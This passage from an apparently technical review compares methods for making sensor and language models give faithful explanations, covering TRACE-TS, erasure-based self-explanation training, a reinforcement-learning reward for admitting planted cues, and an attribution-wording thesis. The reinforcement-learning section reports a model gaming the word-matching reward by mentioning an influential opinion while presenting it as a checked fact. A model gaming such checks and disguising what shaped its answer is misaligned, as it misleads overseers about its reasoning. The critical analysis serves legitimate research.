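Training on bad attributions did not make the student much less accurate, which suggests that its label does not depend on citing the right evidence. When the teacher wrote about randomly chosen regions, the student's observation score fell from 21.49% to 8.71%, but its accuracy fell by only 2.23 percentage points, to 82.20%. With Integrated Gradients alone, accuracy was slightly lower than with random attributions, at 81.60%. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

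Attributions did improve the text. In a blind comparison, five people preferred the traces trained with attributions in 82.4% of 250 judgements, and those trained without them in 8.0%. The majority preferred the attribution-based trace for every recording except some of fairly still activities, such as sitting, where there is little to point to. A comparison with random attributions would have been a stricter test, because both traces would then have referred to specific regions.

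The results for other formats are better evidence that the written trace affects the label:

| What the student learned to write | Average accuracy | Average without USC-HAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linked trace and label | 84.43% | 87.07% |
| Label only | 78.97% | 88.17% |
| Free text and label | 63.86% | 72.60% |
| Steps without links, and label | 61.50% | 69.91% |

Free text and unlinked steps lowered accuracy by over 20 points, although they came from the same teacher's traces. Mistakes in the less structured text may have led the student to the wrong label. Because a separate model was trained on each format, the format could also have affected how well each model learned to use the sensor tokens. Swapping traces between recordings, as in the test for the stair model, would help distinguish between these explanations.

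The paper also says the linked traces improve classification. Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, USC-HAD, where the label-only model scored 23.76% and the full version 68.58%. On the other six datasets, the label-only model was slightly more accurate on average. A single failed training run could therefore explain the apparent benefit, though not the poor results with free text.

Rastogi and colleagues describe Semantic Node Match as a diagnostic measure, not an absolute check of faithfulness. They add that the student can inherit the teacher's errors, and that a different but equally reasonable trace can get a low score. I trust those statements more than the paper's stronger claim that the measure shows whether reasoning stays grounded in the sensor evidence, because the measure never uses the recording.

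### Training a model on its own influences

Another approach takes the training signal from the model that will write the explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two text-only models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ran an erasure test on each word of a text and based the training explanation on the word that most affected the answer's probability. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". The models learned to explain their answers by naming the word, hiding it, or replacing it with one that should change the answer. The researchers tested each explanation by making the edit it implied, and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed.

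| Explanation by the 13B model, on sentiment | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Names a word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Hides a word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replaces a word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. The first two rows look low partly because hiding one word often isn't enough to change an answer. Even hiding the words the researchers had found by experiment changed the 13B model's answer in only 30.4% of sentiment examples.

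Some of the improvement transferred to other tasks. After the 13B model learned to name influential words in sentiment examples, its score for naming them rose by 7.2 points on judging how two sentences are related and by 4.4 points on news topics. Learning one type of explanation also often improved the others. But the models that learned to hide or replace words struggled to do so faithfully on new tasks.

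Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had only learned a fixed trick. The 13B model cited words such as "hate" and "not" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, which they take as a sign of a more general ability. However, most people would expect a classifier to use those words. As in other tests of self-knowledge, a useful control would be to train each model on the other model's influential words.

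Training the 13B model to name words also lowered its accuracy on news topics from 81.5% to 59.7%, which could distort the scores. A less certain model may change its answer more easily, whichever word the tester hides. Hiding random words before and after training would show how much this contributed to the scores.

### Rewarding the right admissions

Cheah and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of example explanations. The model got a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned a planted cue that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training cues had changed the answer, so mentioning every cue would earn only half the possible reward.

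The correlations between influence and mention varied a lot between models and cues:

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | After training, on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

On other datasets, the models trained on random words did little better than chance, so the good result for Qwen3 with opinions is the exception.

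On the familiar datasets, the largest gain from one kind of cue to the other came from training Llama on opinions, which raised its result on random words from 0.048 to 0.178. The paper's discussion reverses this and describes a benefit from training on random words, but its table gives only 0.057 for that direction.

A model could also learn to pass this test without becoming more honest, because the program that detects mentions only looks for matching words. In one example, a colleague's opinion changed Qwen3's answer from B to C. The trained model explained its new answer on other grounds and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." It got the full reward for mentioning the colleague, although it presented the opinion as a claim it had checked rather than as an influence on its answer.

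The explanations also became shorter, particularly when the model predicted that a cue had no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention a cue wrongly, but gives the reader less information. The researchers found no sign that the model was copying more of the prompt to get matches.

Another problem is that they measured each cue's influence only before training. The trained model could therefore be rewarded for mentioning a cue that had changed the original model's answer but no longer affected its own. Cheah and colleagues suggest measuring influence again at every training step. This would take more computation, but the reward would then be based on the cues that affect the model at that step.

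### Putting a classifier's attributions into words

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and use a separate language model to describe its attribution map. In the Leiden University master's thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) did this for a small network that recognised six activities with 90.5% accuracy. The maps came from the classifier that produced the label, unlike those in TRACE-TS.

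A program sorted the attribution scores into strong, moderate and no influence. A fixed template then listed the main features and times, and Llama 3 70B wrote a freer version from the scores.

The language model made two kinds of mistake. The first appeared in artificial data where only a spike in one channel determined the label. When there was no spike, nearly all the scores were close to zero, yet the language model still described some moments as important. When it received the full list of scores and a stated threshold, its explanations of these cases averaged 2.6 out of 5 for faithfulness to the scores. When the program removed the unimportant scores first, they averaged 5.0. The ratings were internal to the project and covered only 20 recordings, but the failure is easy to recognise and filtering is a simple remedy.

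With real movement data, the language model sometimes mistook importance scores for sensor readings and inferred movements from them, so Pourghasem had to instruct it to describe only what was important and not what happened in the signal. The teacher in TRACE-TS, by contrast, had to describe the movement, although it received importance scores without the sensor readings.

Twelve people, three of them familiar with methods for explaining AI, then each compared the two kinds of text for 12 recordings. They preferred the language model's version in 77.8% of responses. The nine non-experts rated it significantly more faithful than the template, even though the template copies its statements directly from the scores. The three experts' ratings showed no clear difference in faithfulness.

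Pourghasem suggests that the template seemed less faithful because it was unclear. This seems likely, and it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that such ratings measure plausibility. The significance tests also treat repeated ratings from the same few people as independent, so they overstate how certain the differences are.

Most participants found text and plots together more helpful than either alone. One practical design would show the language model's text beside the plot and use a program to check that every feature and time in the text appears on the filtered list.

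### Choosing an approach

Someone building a system that labels sensor recordings has at least four options:

| Option | Where the stated reasons come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, as in OpenTSLM | Example arguments for known labels | The reasons may have nothing to do with the model |
| Text from another model's attributions, as in TRACE-TS | Regions that the expert used | The student may use different evidence |
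| Text from the model's own attributions, as in Pourghasem's thesis | Regions that affect this model's label | The map or its wording may be wrong |
| A simpler model with no written rationale | The model's own calculation | It may be less accurate, or cover fewer tasks |

Free text is the most flexible option and suits questions whose answers need a paragraph. It is a poor choice for plain activity labels because it lowered accuracy in the TRACE-TS experiments and its reasons are the hardest to check. Linked traces are better if users want to inspect the evidence, as long as the developer presents them as claims about the recording and not as the cause of the label.

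I think the model's own attributions are the best starting point for users who want to know why the system chose a label. A developer could combine these attributions with TRACE-TS by computing new ones for the student model and having the teacher model rewrite the traces around them, this time with the signal values in the prompt. Retraining would change the student again, so the developer would need to repeat the process until the attributions stabilized, and then confirm them with erasure tests.

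Doi and colleagues' method would also work in principle for sensor data, with stretches of signal in place of words. The stair recording has 60 patches across its three axes, so finding the most influential patch takes 60 extra runs of the model. For a training set of 68,500 such recordings, about the size of OpenTSLM's activity set, that comes to 4.1 million runs, which is probably still feasible with a small model. Hiding one patch at a time would miss evidence that appears in several patches, such as repeated peaks.

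The case for a simpler model is stronger than the average accuracies suggest. Choosing the best plain classifier for each of the seven datasets would give an average of 83.87%, just below the 84.43% for TRACE-TS, though choosing by test results slightly inflates the first figure. These classifiers are neural networks, so they aren't interpretable either, but they don't give users explanations that may be false.

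Some models are simple enough that the calculation is the explanation. For example, a stair detector could add up points for a few measured features and convert the total into a probability:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.7 |
| Forearm tilt | +1.5 |
| Strong push-off | +0.6 |
| Two steps a second | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.4 |

The standard logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁴), gives "walking upstairs" a probability of 0.80. The table shows exactly how the model reached that number, including that step rate made no difference. Neither Rastogi and colleagues nor Pourghasem tested a model of this kind, so its accuracy on their data is unknown. Such a model also depends on someone choosing the right features in advance, which is easier for climbing stairs than for reading an ECG.
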